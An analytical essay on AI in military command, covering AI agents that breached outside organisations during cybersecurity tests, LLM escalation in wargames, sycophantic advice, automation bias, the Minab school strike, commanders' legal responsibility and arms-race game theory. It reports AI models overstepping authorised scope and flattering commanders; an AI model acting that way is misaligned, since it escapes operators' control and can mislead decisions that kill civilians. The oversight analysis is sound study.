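OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026 (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

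These cases are only indirect evidence about military command. The agents in the first two were doing cybersecurity tests, in which breaking into systems is often the task, and Anthropic had configured its tests wrongly. A command system might overstep much less often. But a staff that writes limits in a hurry during a war will also get some of them wrong. The incidents make it hard to assume that a capable agent will stop where its operators meant it to.

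### Would a machine obey better than a frightened officer?

Supporters of AI command can reasonably reply that MacArthur was proud and wanted to finish the war, and that the generals in Cuba were expecting an American attack. A well-specified machine wouldn't be tired, vain or afraid for its life. Its designers could also place the limit outside the AI, in a simple program that blocks any strike order with coordinates on the mainland, whatever the AI recommends. Such a block could well be more reliable than an officer at enforcing limits that can be drawn on a map.

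Many limits, including any on provocative jamming, are harder to write down, so a system would have to interpret an instruction such as "avoid escalation". In the Taiwan Strait game, the president told advisers to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation, in that order of priority. When Lamparth and colleagues added these priorities to GPT-3.5's briefing, it more often recommended firing on the Chinese vessels. It may have put the first priority ahead of the third, as some officers would. The same change did not make GPT-4 more likely to recommend firing, so a better model may help.

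Payne's results are mixed. Claude often threatened strategic nuclear attack but never chose all-out war, nor did GPT-5.2, even when it was about to lose. Those limits look fairly firm, but nobody had ordered the models to observe them, and GPT-5.2 abandoned its usual restraint at lower levels of escalation when it faced a deadline. Payne also suggests that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, which would mean that a frightened human officer may sometimes be safer than an AI.

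Rosen and Anderson-Samways call for tests of how faithfully these systems follow their operators' intent in realistic scenarios, including ones with time pressure and a risk of escalation. Such tests would provide the evidence needed to support the reply. Each trial should give the AI a clear limit and a strong military reason to break it, and some should cut its link to the commander. Officers should face the same trials. The testers should count unnecessary refusals as well as violations, because a system that never fired would obey its limits but be useless.

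Testers would need to run many trials. If an AI committed no violations in 3,000 independent trials, they could be about 95% confident that its true violation rate was below 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a headquarters that issued ten orders a day close to some limit would still break one about every hundred days. That might be better than human officers, whose rate nobody has measured in this way. The estimate would hold only if the war resembled the trials, and an enemy who had studied the system would try hard to create conditions that the trials hadn't covered.

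## Does a human who approves an AI's plan control it?

Human approval of every proposal can protect people from an AI that might widen a war or exceed its orders, but only if the approver can recognise a bad proposal and has a realistic chance of refusing it. A commander can still sign every order after losing both that ability and that chance.

### What happens before the signature

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an analyst who asks a decision-support system for targets and gets a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each. The analyst picks a target that is about to move, so he or she asks for strike options using only forces already nearby. The system returns one, with a warning that its munition has a larger blast radius. The officers can then weigh the risk to civilians against the chance of losing the target, but only because the system included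 the warning about the blast radius, which they might never have known about otherwise.

The wording of an option can also affect whether a human approves it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) warns that decision-support systems can undermine judgement through framing effects, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated in 1981. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described one programme as certain to save 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when they described it as certain to let 400 die. In the blockade case, software could accurately present the strike on the mainland missile sites either as a way to save destroyers or as an added risk of nuclear war.

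Language models also tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. It comes partly from training, in which people rate the model's answers and often prefer the ones that agree with them. On 9 June 2026 the PLA's official newspaper, PLA Daily, called this a "severe threat". It argued that a model that caters to a commander's preferences may distort its assessments and ignore alternatives, which makes miscalculation and collateral damage more likely (Liu, 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry that American systems might similarly understate civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission.

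This article suggests that people in rival armed forces have noticed the same defect, though, like Rong and Hu's, it isn't official policy. In the blockade case, the defect would do the most damage when the commander is considering mainland strikes. If her questions show that she leans towards striking, the AI may give her a steadily stronger case for it, and she may mistake each new answer for independent support.

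Time pressure makes this worse. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, notes that people defer more to automated systems under the kind of stress that war produces. She also warns that a human at the end of an automated process may be "ornamental", reassuring but with no real effect on the decision.

Refusing a plan also takes skill, which officers may lose if they rarely plan without AI. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list this danger but cite no military evidence for it. Some evidence comes from medicine, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found growths in 28% of patients before the clinics adopted it and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop.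 But the doctors were experienced, and the drop took only months.

Today's theatre commanders learned to plan without AI, but their successors may not. An armed force could require its staffs to practise planning without AI several times a year, as airline pilots practise flying by hand, but a headquarters at war would struggle to find the time.

### Agents that choose the evidence

Davidovic (2026), a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that a human's final approval is little more than "window-dressing" when AI agents built on language models combine intelligence or manage a battle.

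With older software, someone decides beforehand what it should look for and when it should ask a human. An agent can decide these things as it goes. In her example, a commander thinks that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and asks the agent which. The agent searches all the available sensor data, finds a little blue that matches the hostage's clothes, and names the most likely truck. Such an agent could also send a drone for a closer look without asking anyone, or accept weaker evidence because of an earlier case in its memory. These abilities make it useful, but they also let the agent decide how much evidence is enough.

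Davidovic sets a modest minimum for human control: human judgement must help explain why a strike happened. She compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer never mentioned the man's alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's omission is the main reason for the mistake.

She considers two other defences. One is that people exercise judgement when they build and test the agent. She thinks this is too far removed from the result, because the agent keeps changing its plan as events change. The other is that humans could watch the agent at work. She replies that it does far too much for a person to follow, so another AI would have to watch it.

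The prosecutor example shows that a person can sign a decision without knowing the most important fact about it, but it doesn't show that the commander contributes nothing. An order to reopen the sea lanes without attacking the mainland explains a good deal about what gets hit, and Davidovic herself counts a mission's purpose as one of the two main causes of a strike. A prosecutor can also ask the police what other evidence they have, so Davidovic's argument is strongest where a commander cannot see the evidence that the agent discarded. Designers could make agents list what they rejected and why, but CSET warns that language models sometimes fabricate their justifications.

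Davidovic thinks a ban on such agents would be unrealistic, and she admits it is unclear how far armed forces have got with them. She suggests tougher testing, limits that no language model interprets, and rules on how far human judgement may be from the outcome.

### How often do people follow bad advice?

In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured automation bias by surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for a study published in 2024. Respondents had to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile and could change their answer after getting advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those with the most experience.

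*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the results of the same test, run in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compares the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

All participants first practised telling the aircraft apart by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they received a recommendation after giving their answer, and it was right or wrong at random. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing tests. They measured automation bias only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

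| | Cadets, 2025 | Public, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to follow wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public. (The estimated chances are about double the figures above them because only about half the advice was wrong.) Cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser was well tested, changing their answers in 8.5% of cases when it was and 4.6% when it wasn't. The public hardly distinguished between the two.

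It is less clear that training made the difference. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, but Kahn and colleagues did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones, and acknowledge that they can't prove the link. The cadets were also better at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. But background in AI did not predict who would follow bad advice, so something other than lessons about AI may have protected the cadets.

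The last row of the table is hard to interpret. Kahn and colleagues describe it as the rejection of correct advice that contradicted the person's first answer. But they counted about as many rounds as the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that they included rounds where the person was already right and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change. Distrust of good advice can still kill. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board, after its crew rejected the correct identification by the ship's computer.

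The experiment's main limitation for theatre command is that the cadets could check the advice by looking at the aircraft, while a commander has nothing comparable to look at when an AI recommends a plan for the next fortnight. The experiment also measured only errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, and not errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system gave no warning. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. If that holds in headquarters, staffs will check a better system less, and its remaining mistakes will be harder to catch.

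### How long does a review take?

Even an officer with no automation bias needs time to check things. The sums here are illustrations, not records of any real headquarters.

If a headquarters has to review 1,000 targets a day with 20 reviewers, each working one 12-hour shift, it has 14,400 minutes of review time, or about 14 minutes per target. With four reviewers, it has under three minutes per target. These figures assume that nobody takes a break and only one person reviews each target. The number of targets is realistic, since US forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, although staffs can review many targets before a war begins.

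Fourteen minutes may be enough to confirm that a launcher is where it was yesterday, but probably not to find out what has happened to a building over several years. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. If the same 20 people reviewed targets at three stages, they would have less than five minutes for each target at each stage.

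A commander who approves a plan of 1,000 linked choices after a one-hour briefing has an average of 3.6 seconds per choice. She also needs to know whether the choices fit together, and 1,000 choices make 499,500 pairs.

A commander or her staff could examine a few items closely and trust the rest, instead of dividing her hour evenly. This works well against widespread faults. If 5% of the targets on a list were bad, a thorough check of 50 chosen at random would have a better than 90% chance of finding at least one. The 20 reviewers could spend nearly five hours on each target. But if only one of the 1,000 targets were a school, the same check would have a 5% chance of finding it.

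### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported that at least 175 people had been killed and that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible.

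The Pentagon had still not published its full report by mid-October, when an official said the investigation was continuing. Lawmakers say an initial version was ready in April and Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. Much of what outsiders know about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen current and former ones.

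The mistake began with old data. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By 2017 commercial satellite images showed walls between the school and the compound, and by 2018 they showed a football pitch and children's play markings. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, but in a system not connected to the main database for developing targets. Staff reviewed the building again in later years but did not update that database.

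The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess the risk to civilians, and none of their members reviewed the site before the attack, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

AI's part in this is disputed. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Maven had also helped the staff cut target preparation from hours to minutes. If the officials are right, the staff made an error of omission, taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the target was sound. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Palantir has since given Maven tools that look for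 inconsistencies in intelligence.

CNN's sources described a different failure. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the alerts came from a different program or reached different people, but they call for different remedies. Staff who expect warnings that the software can't give need to learn its limits, while those who ignore warnings need more time or a commander who insists on the check.

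The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI models or other programs were to blame. Nothing made public since shows that an AI chose the school or malfunctioned. People let the record go out of date, and reviewers missed the problem long before the war. AI seems to have helped a headquarters act on that record faster, while fewer people were checking for danger to civilians. But software that could read both databases might have prevented the strike.

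### What a headquarters could do about it

CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* came out in 2025, before the war. It recommends five safeguards:

- Commanders should set the time, place and conditions for using a decision-support system, and prepare their forces to adjust its settings as risks change.
- Operators should train on its limits, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an examination.
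- Units that use these systems should renew their certification regularly.
- Each unit should have a responsible AI officer, who spreads new information and reports mishaps.
- That officer should record the system's flaws and its users' mistakes.

Training might have helped the staff who expected Maven to catch old intelligence. A commander could also have required a recent image and a fresh check of each building's use before it went on the list. But other units can learn from records only if they can read them, and the report on Minab is still unpublished.

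None of the five safeguards directly gives a reviewer more time. CSET warns that organisations may rely too heavily on convenient software in extreme situations, when they are willing to accept more risk. According to officials cited by Bloomberg, the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets. Commanders and governments can control the number of targets without understanding the software. At 300 targets a day, the 20 reviewers in the earlier calculation would have 48 minutes for each. The drawback is that the enemy would also have longer to hide its launchers.

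### Who answers for the plan?

The law of war assumes that commanders can find out what their forces are doing. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires commanders to prevent breaches by the people under their command and to act against those who commit them. Under Article 86, superiors share responsibility for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or should have concluded it from information they had, and did not do everything feasible to stop or punish it.

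The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, has a similar rule in Article 28. A military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures. The crimes must also have resulted from her failure to control those forces properly.

These rules require knowledge and control because it would be unfair to punish a commander for something she could neither foresee nor prevent. They also assume that a subordinate has broken the law. An AI can't commit a crime under existing law. Most war crimes require intent or knowledge, and the officer who trusted the AI may honestly have believed that a school was a barracks. A series of honest mistakes could therefore kill 150 people without anyone committing a crime that the commander failed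 to prevent.

Investigators may not accept that a mistake was honest or excusable. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. Its report is not binding, and the finding that Hindustan Times quotes is against the country, not a particular officer. The International Criminal Court is unlikely to settle the matter, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Rome Statute. China and Russia haven't either. The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, though it accepts some of its rules as customary law.

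A commander also answers for her own decisions, and this may matter more when AI drafts the plan. Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military. Reviewers may have only three minutes per target because of how many targets, how many reviewers and which software somebody chose. It seems fairer to judge what was feasible by those choices than by what the reviewers could do in three minutes.

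So an officer can be held responsible for a plan she could not examine, if she could have avoided being in that position. She has a better excuse if her superiors imposed the pace and the system on her. Blaming her would then let the people with real control escape responsibility. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone blamed in this way a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

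An example on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, shows how little guidance such an officer may have. A commander receives a strike recommendation from an ally's AI at 2:47 in the morning. The AI's confidence score is 0.94, and he has ninety seconds to decide. No published Australian doctrine specifies what standard applies. The article proposes five questions for the legal officer to ask, beginning with whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, which somebody needed to ask about Minab. But the legal officer has only thirty seconds to advise, or six seconds per question.

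### Commanders never checked everything

Supporters of AI planning can reply that human staffs already give commanders plans that the commanders can't fully check. A staff can also slant the wording of an option, and some staff officers flatter their superiors. Supporters could argue that if a commander's signature on a staff's plan counts as control, her signature on an AI's plan should count too.

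When people write a plan, the commander's signature is only one of the checks on it. Many people work on the plan, and each understands a small part of it and can object. The commander can question any of them and dismiss anyone who misleads her. If AI takes over that work and the staff shrinks, she loses many of these checks, even though the approval procedure stays the same.

People also tend to make different mistakes, whereas several headquarters using the same model may all make the same one. This protection is far from complete, as the repeated reviews of the Minab site showed. AI could strengthen it. A second program, built by another company and using other data, could check each target for reasons to reject it, and fatigue wouldn't affect its nine-hundredth check. Officers could also use the time AI saves them to question its plans, as Jensen hopes, provided that their superiors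 don't use that time to demand more targets.

A headquarters could test whether its reviewers catch errors. Airport security services insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. A headquarters could plant faulty targets in its review queue, with a block to prevent anyone from striking them, and count how many the reviewers reject. During exercises, it could hide a serious flaw in a campaign plan and give the commander and her staff only as much time to find it as they would have in a war. If the reviewers caught nearly all the planted targets, the headquarters would have good reason to trust their approval. If they caught one in ten, it could add reviewers or cut the number of targets, and run the test again.

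## Would military competition push human commanders out?

A headquarters that cuts its target list to give reviewers more time takes a risk, because its enemy may not do the same. Some writers think this kind of pressure will eventually remove human commanders altogether. Suppose an AI can choose and order the next move in a second, while a general needs half an hour. By the time she has decided, the situation has changed. Her side keeps losing battles until her government hands command to an AI or loses the war. The rival government can foresee this, so it hands over command first, even if neither government likes the idea of AI command.

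*The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that a decision cycle runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision, however fast the software gathers information. It says a rival that removes the person works orders of magnitude faster. The worst choice, in its view, is to keep a reviewer who can't really check the AI's work, because the review slows decisions without making them safer.

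Human commanders could be replaced without any single decision to remove them. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, expect military leaders to compare people with faster and cheaper AI systems and conclude that the AI should replace them. Refusing a better system may look irresponsible. White (2026), of the US Army War College, suggests that when events move too fast for human decisions to keep up, commanders might set a confidence level in advance and let the system act whenever its prediction exceeds that level. They would then be choosing the conditions for action rather than each action. White thinks the American armed forces are already moving this way, perhaps without realising how far they have gone.

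In 2024, Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a symposium that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision (The Washington Times, 2024). He added that somebody would always take responsibility for deploying the technology. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the PLA also wants AI so that it can act faster than its adversaries.

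The argument that military competition would push human commanders out is much weaker if a half-hour delay for human review rarely matters in a campaign, or if rivals can restrain each other.

### Half an hour of review

Suppose the commander in the blockade case takes 30 minutes to review whatever an AI proposes. Her air plan takes three days to prepare, so the review uses less than 1% of the cycle. She has a day or two to think about the missile sites on the mainland, so the review uses 1–2% of that time. After the radar goes silent she has ten minutes, and the review would take three times as long. The speed argument therefore applies to the radar decision and hardly at all to the other two.

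The argument for removing human review might apply more widely if AI shortened the three-day cycle, but crews would still need the 24-hour flying day to fly their sorties, refuel and rearm. Even if planning took no time, dropping the half-hour review would shorten the cycle only from 24.5 hours to 24, or about 2%. Ships are slower still, and a convoy making 15 knots would cover only 7.5 nautical miles during the review.

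Long sequences of decisions are a bigger problem. If 20 decisions in a day each depended on the one before, and the commander took half an hour over each, she would add ten hours of delay, which an enemy could exploit. She could avoid most of that delay by making only the two or three decisions that might widen the war and leaving the rest to AI. A commander under competitive pressure can therefore give up routine decisions and still remain in command.

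The Cipher Brief article concedes that humans add real value in planning and logistics, and limits its argument to decisions where the difference in speed between attack and defence determines the outcome. Its main example is cyber-attack. An industry tracker called the Zero Day Clock measures how long attackers take, on average, to exploit a software flaw after it becomes public. The average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A defender who waits a day for a human to approve each repair may be too late.

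White's examples of machines that already act on their own predictions are mostly tactical too, such as the Aegis air-defence system and Ukrainian drones that finish an attack after jamming cuts their link. At the operational level, he mentions software that attaches a confidence level to each course of action. He thinks such software is moving commanders towards approving actions in advance, but he doesn't name a headquarters where software launches a campaign plan once its confidence is high enough.

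### Do faster decisions win campaigns?

Much of the military enthusiasm for speed comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot. He described combat as a cycle, the OODA loop, in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. A pilot who completes the cycle faster leaves the opponent reacting to moves that are already over. The model describes dogfights well, but critics cited by CSIS see little use for it in managing nuclear brinkmanship or an insurgency. From the Green Notebook's *The Weakness of OODA* (2021) notes that many forces win their battles and then lose the war. A fast decision can also be a bad one, or come at the wrong time, according to JAPCC's *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*.

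The German invasion of France in May 1940 gives the speed argument some support. French orders could take a day or two to reach the front, while German commanders with radios decided within hours. Slow command was one of the reasons France lost so quickly. But people commanded both armies, and the delays that hurt the French were many times longer than half an hour.

The war with Iran is the best recent test, though still a poor one. CNA's *Iran is ending the dream of remote-controlled war* quotes Admiral Cooper as saying that AI tools could do in seconds targeting work that used to take hours or days. In Banker's *AI "държи изпити" на бойното поле в Иран* (2026), Jessica Dorsey, who studies military AI at Utrecht University, observes that American forces struck about as many targets in four days as the coalition against Islamic State had in its first six months. The slower campaign ended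 in 2019 when Islamic State lost the last of its territory, although it took more than four years and relied on local armies.

The faster campaign had not produced a victory by late November 2026, almost nine months after it began. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers still using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. He said the targeting systems find as many valuable targets as possible but don't assess whether striking them will win the war.

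Physical limits explain part of this. Iran is large and mountainous, it keeps much of its arsenal in bunkers, and some of its mobile launchers survived constant surveillance. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* that Iran also hit radars, satellite links and aircraft at American bases in five Gulf states. The war also badly depleted American missile stocks, according to UNIAN's Ukrainian news report *Китай хоче замінити генералів штучним інтелектом, і це рецепт катастрофи*. If a headquarters chooses targets faster than factories can replace missiles, it will run out sooner.

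The American campaign might still have gone worse with slower targeting, and planners had long expected that a decisive win would take ground forces, which no targeting system can supply. The two sides were also unevenly matched, and speed might matter more between two equally equipped states, each trying to hit the other's ships and aircraft first. No such war has taken place. The evidence so far suggests that faster command helps in a campaign, but not so much that the slower side must lose.

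American policy seems more certain. The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January has a section headed "Speed wins". That section is mainly about how fast the armed forces learn and adopt AI, and elsewhere Hegseth asks for new models within 30 days of their public release. A headquarters could adopt AI that quickly and keep all its commanders. But Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite pursue what its operators intend. He ordered officials to measure the operational cycle times of the main projects. Officials who are scored on speed may come to see human review mainly as a delay. The Navy has since adopted the same trade-off, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

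### A repeated prisoner's dilemma

Even a modest advantage from AI command could make both sides drop human command. The prisoner's dilemma is the usual model for this, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) applies it to arms races. Suppose two states have promised to keep humans in command. In each period, a state either complies or cheats by secretly using AI command. It gets a payoff of *R* if both comply, *T* if it cheats alone, *P* if both cheat and *S* if it complies while the other cheats, with *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. If the game lasts only one period, each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Both then get *P*, although both prefer *R*.

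Playing repeatedly can change this, because each state can threaten to switch to AI command for good once it discovers that the other has cheated. Let *k* be the number of periods before cheating comes to light, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on the next period compared with this one. Complying forever is worth

*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − δ).

A cheat gets *T* for *k* periods and *P* in every period after that, which is worth

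[*T*(1 − δ^k) + *P*δ^k]/(1 − δ).

Complying is at least as good when *R* ≥ *T*(1 − δ^k) + *P*δ^k. Rearranging gives δ^k(*T* − *P*) ≥ *T* − *R*, and therefore

δ^k ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The table shows the lowest δ at which complying pays, with *R* = 3 and *P* = 1.

| Periods before discovery (*k*) | Large gain from cheating (*T* = 5) | Small gain from cheating (*T* = 3.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
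| 4 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

An agreement is harder to keep when cheating takes longer to discover, and easier to keep when there is less to gain from it. The evidence about speed matters a great deal because it is mostly evidence about *T*, the payoff from cheating. If AI command would help only in a few ten-minute emergencies, *T* may be barely above *R*, the payoff when both sides comply. But governments act on their own estimates of *T*, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* warns that the companies selling military AI may have exaggerated the threats that make it seem necessary.

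The lowest δ also depends on *P*. If two AI commands could provoke each other into a war that neither government wanted, *P* might be as low as −5. With *T* = 3.4 and *k* = 4, the lowest δ would fall from 0.64 to 0.47. Fujimoto and Benz suggest for a similar reason that each state might benefit from insisting that its adversaries keep humans in control, even if it does not trust those humans at all. However, a very low *P* makes the threat less believable, because carrying it out also hurts the state that made it.

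### Where the model is too simple

The formula assumes that a state expects its rival to comply, but much of the speed argument is about the fear that it won't. Suppose *T* = 3.4, *k* = 4 and δ = 0.9, and a state suspects that its rival has been cheating from the start. If *S* is 0, the state still does better by complying unless it thinks the chance of cheating is above about 77%. If *S* is −5, perhaps because complying while the rival cheats would mean losing a fleet, that threshold drops to about 36%. A government could therefore give up human command because it fears its rival is cheating, even if it has no wish to cheat itself.

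War is harder to fit into the model. If a period is a month, a government at peace might well have a δ of 0.99. With *T* = 5, it would do better by complying even if its rival took more than five years to discover cheating. But δ also has to include the chance that there is no next period, and a government that expects to fall within weeks has little reason to care about punishment next month. At a δ of 0.8, complying is better only if the rival would discover cheating within three months when *T* = 5, or within eight months when *T* = 3.4.

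AI command also brings little benefit until a war starts. A state could comply for years while keeping a hidden system ready, then switch it on when fighting begins and the future matters least to it. If both sides knew which round would be the last, each would cheat in it. Neither would then have a reason to comply in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the agreement would fail from the start. Governments rarely know which round will be the last, which makes the agreement easier to sustain, but a desperate government may think it has reached that round.

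The two sides also have different payoffs, and both must find compliance worthwhile. Suppose a state is losing ground under the present arrangement, so its *R* is only 1.5, its *P* is 1 and its *T* is 3. With *k* = 4, it would need a δ of 0.93. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises a similar worry that automated nuclear launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Its precedent is the Soviet "dead hand", a system for retaliating after an attack had killed the country's leaders.

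A state that is ahead may be no keener on an agreement. If it expects to win a contest between two AI commands, its *P* is higher than its *R*, and it will not comply at any δ below 1. The American strategy of January 2026 is based on the belief that the United States leads in military AI and should build on that lead. An American government that believed this lead extended to command would have little reason to give it up, unless it feared what two AI commands might do to each other.

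An agreement would also be harder to keep if some rivals hadn't signed it. The United States and China could both want to comply but worry about Russia, for example. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes how a new capability spreads when one state demonstrates it and others feel pressure to match it. After drones proved decisive in Ukraine, armed forces elsewhere invested in autonomous systems and AI for command. A state could still keep AI command ready for one enemy and promise not to use it against another, if the other could somehow verify that promise.

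### Rulers want officers who answer to them

All these payoffs are for states, but rulers make the choice, and many rulers worry about their own generals as well as foreign ones. Rulers have often accepted slower command to keep control of their own generals.

In the PLA, a military commander shares authority with a political commissar, who represents the Communist Party. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, warn that this system could limit rapid response and cause confusion in a war. The party's leaders regard it as a strength because it reinforces their control. They have kept it, which suggests that states do not always put speed first. The United States made a similar choice with its nuclear weapons in Europe. From 1962 it fitted them with coded locks, so that a commander under attack could not use them until the code arrived.

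A general is also useful to a ruler because she can be held responsible for the result, unlike an AI, and she plans the campaign knowing this. If an AI loses the campaign, the blame falls on the people who chose the software, possibly including the ruler.

Governments sometimes benefit from officers who don't follow procedure. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov correctly judged it a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. Fujimoto and Benz describe his decision as a kind of disobedience and ask whether anyone should build a system too dangerous to allow for it. Petrov worked in a warning centre and did not command a campaign, but the commander whose radar has gone silent faces much the same problem.

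Few rulers value disobedience in their commanders until it has saved them. Deccan Herald's *How China's leader lost faith in his generals* describes internal speeches in which Xi Jinping treated any sign of disobedience as the start of a political threat. The number of generals he has removed suggests he means it.

### What the PLA's newspaper prints about commanders

More than 100 senior PLA officers have lost their posts or gone missing since 2022, according to CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who ran its Joint Staff Department. *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the party expelled both men in September. According to China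 Leadership Monitor, Xi Jinping had rarely dismissed operational commanders in earlier purges, possibly because he needed their expertise.

Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, connects the purges to AI in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026). He searched more than 145,000 articles that PLA Daily published between January 2018 and June 2026. He used Chinese keywords to find the roughly 57,000 about AI, command or party control, then counted those that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision or responsibility for it.

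| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, "intelligent" warfare or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 |
| Affirm the human commander's final say | 45 | 153 |

Articles affirming human command grew 3.4-fold while all AI coverage grew 2.6-fold, so their share of that coverage rose only from about 4.7% to 6.1%. Growth in articles linking AI to command, which roughly tripled in the same years, accounts for most of that rise. The paper has kept supporting human command as its interest in AI has grown, but it hasn't become much more insistent.

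Its reason is that only a human can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Lim found that articles defended human command in operational language over 20 times as often as in terms of party control. He cautions that keyword counts measure how often a newspaper uses a phrase rather than exactly what each article argues, and that they reflect the institution's published position rather than its officers' private views.

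Lim argues that Xi may be relying on AI to make up for the commanders he has removed. Five of the six men Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 have gone, and the sixth made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. Full generals still lead only two of the five theatre commands, Eastern and Central. Lim draws partly on three CSET researchers who studied thousands of PLA procurement requests. They concluded that China's leaders distrust their own chain of command and want AI decision support to make up for the PLA's lack of combat experience, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

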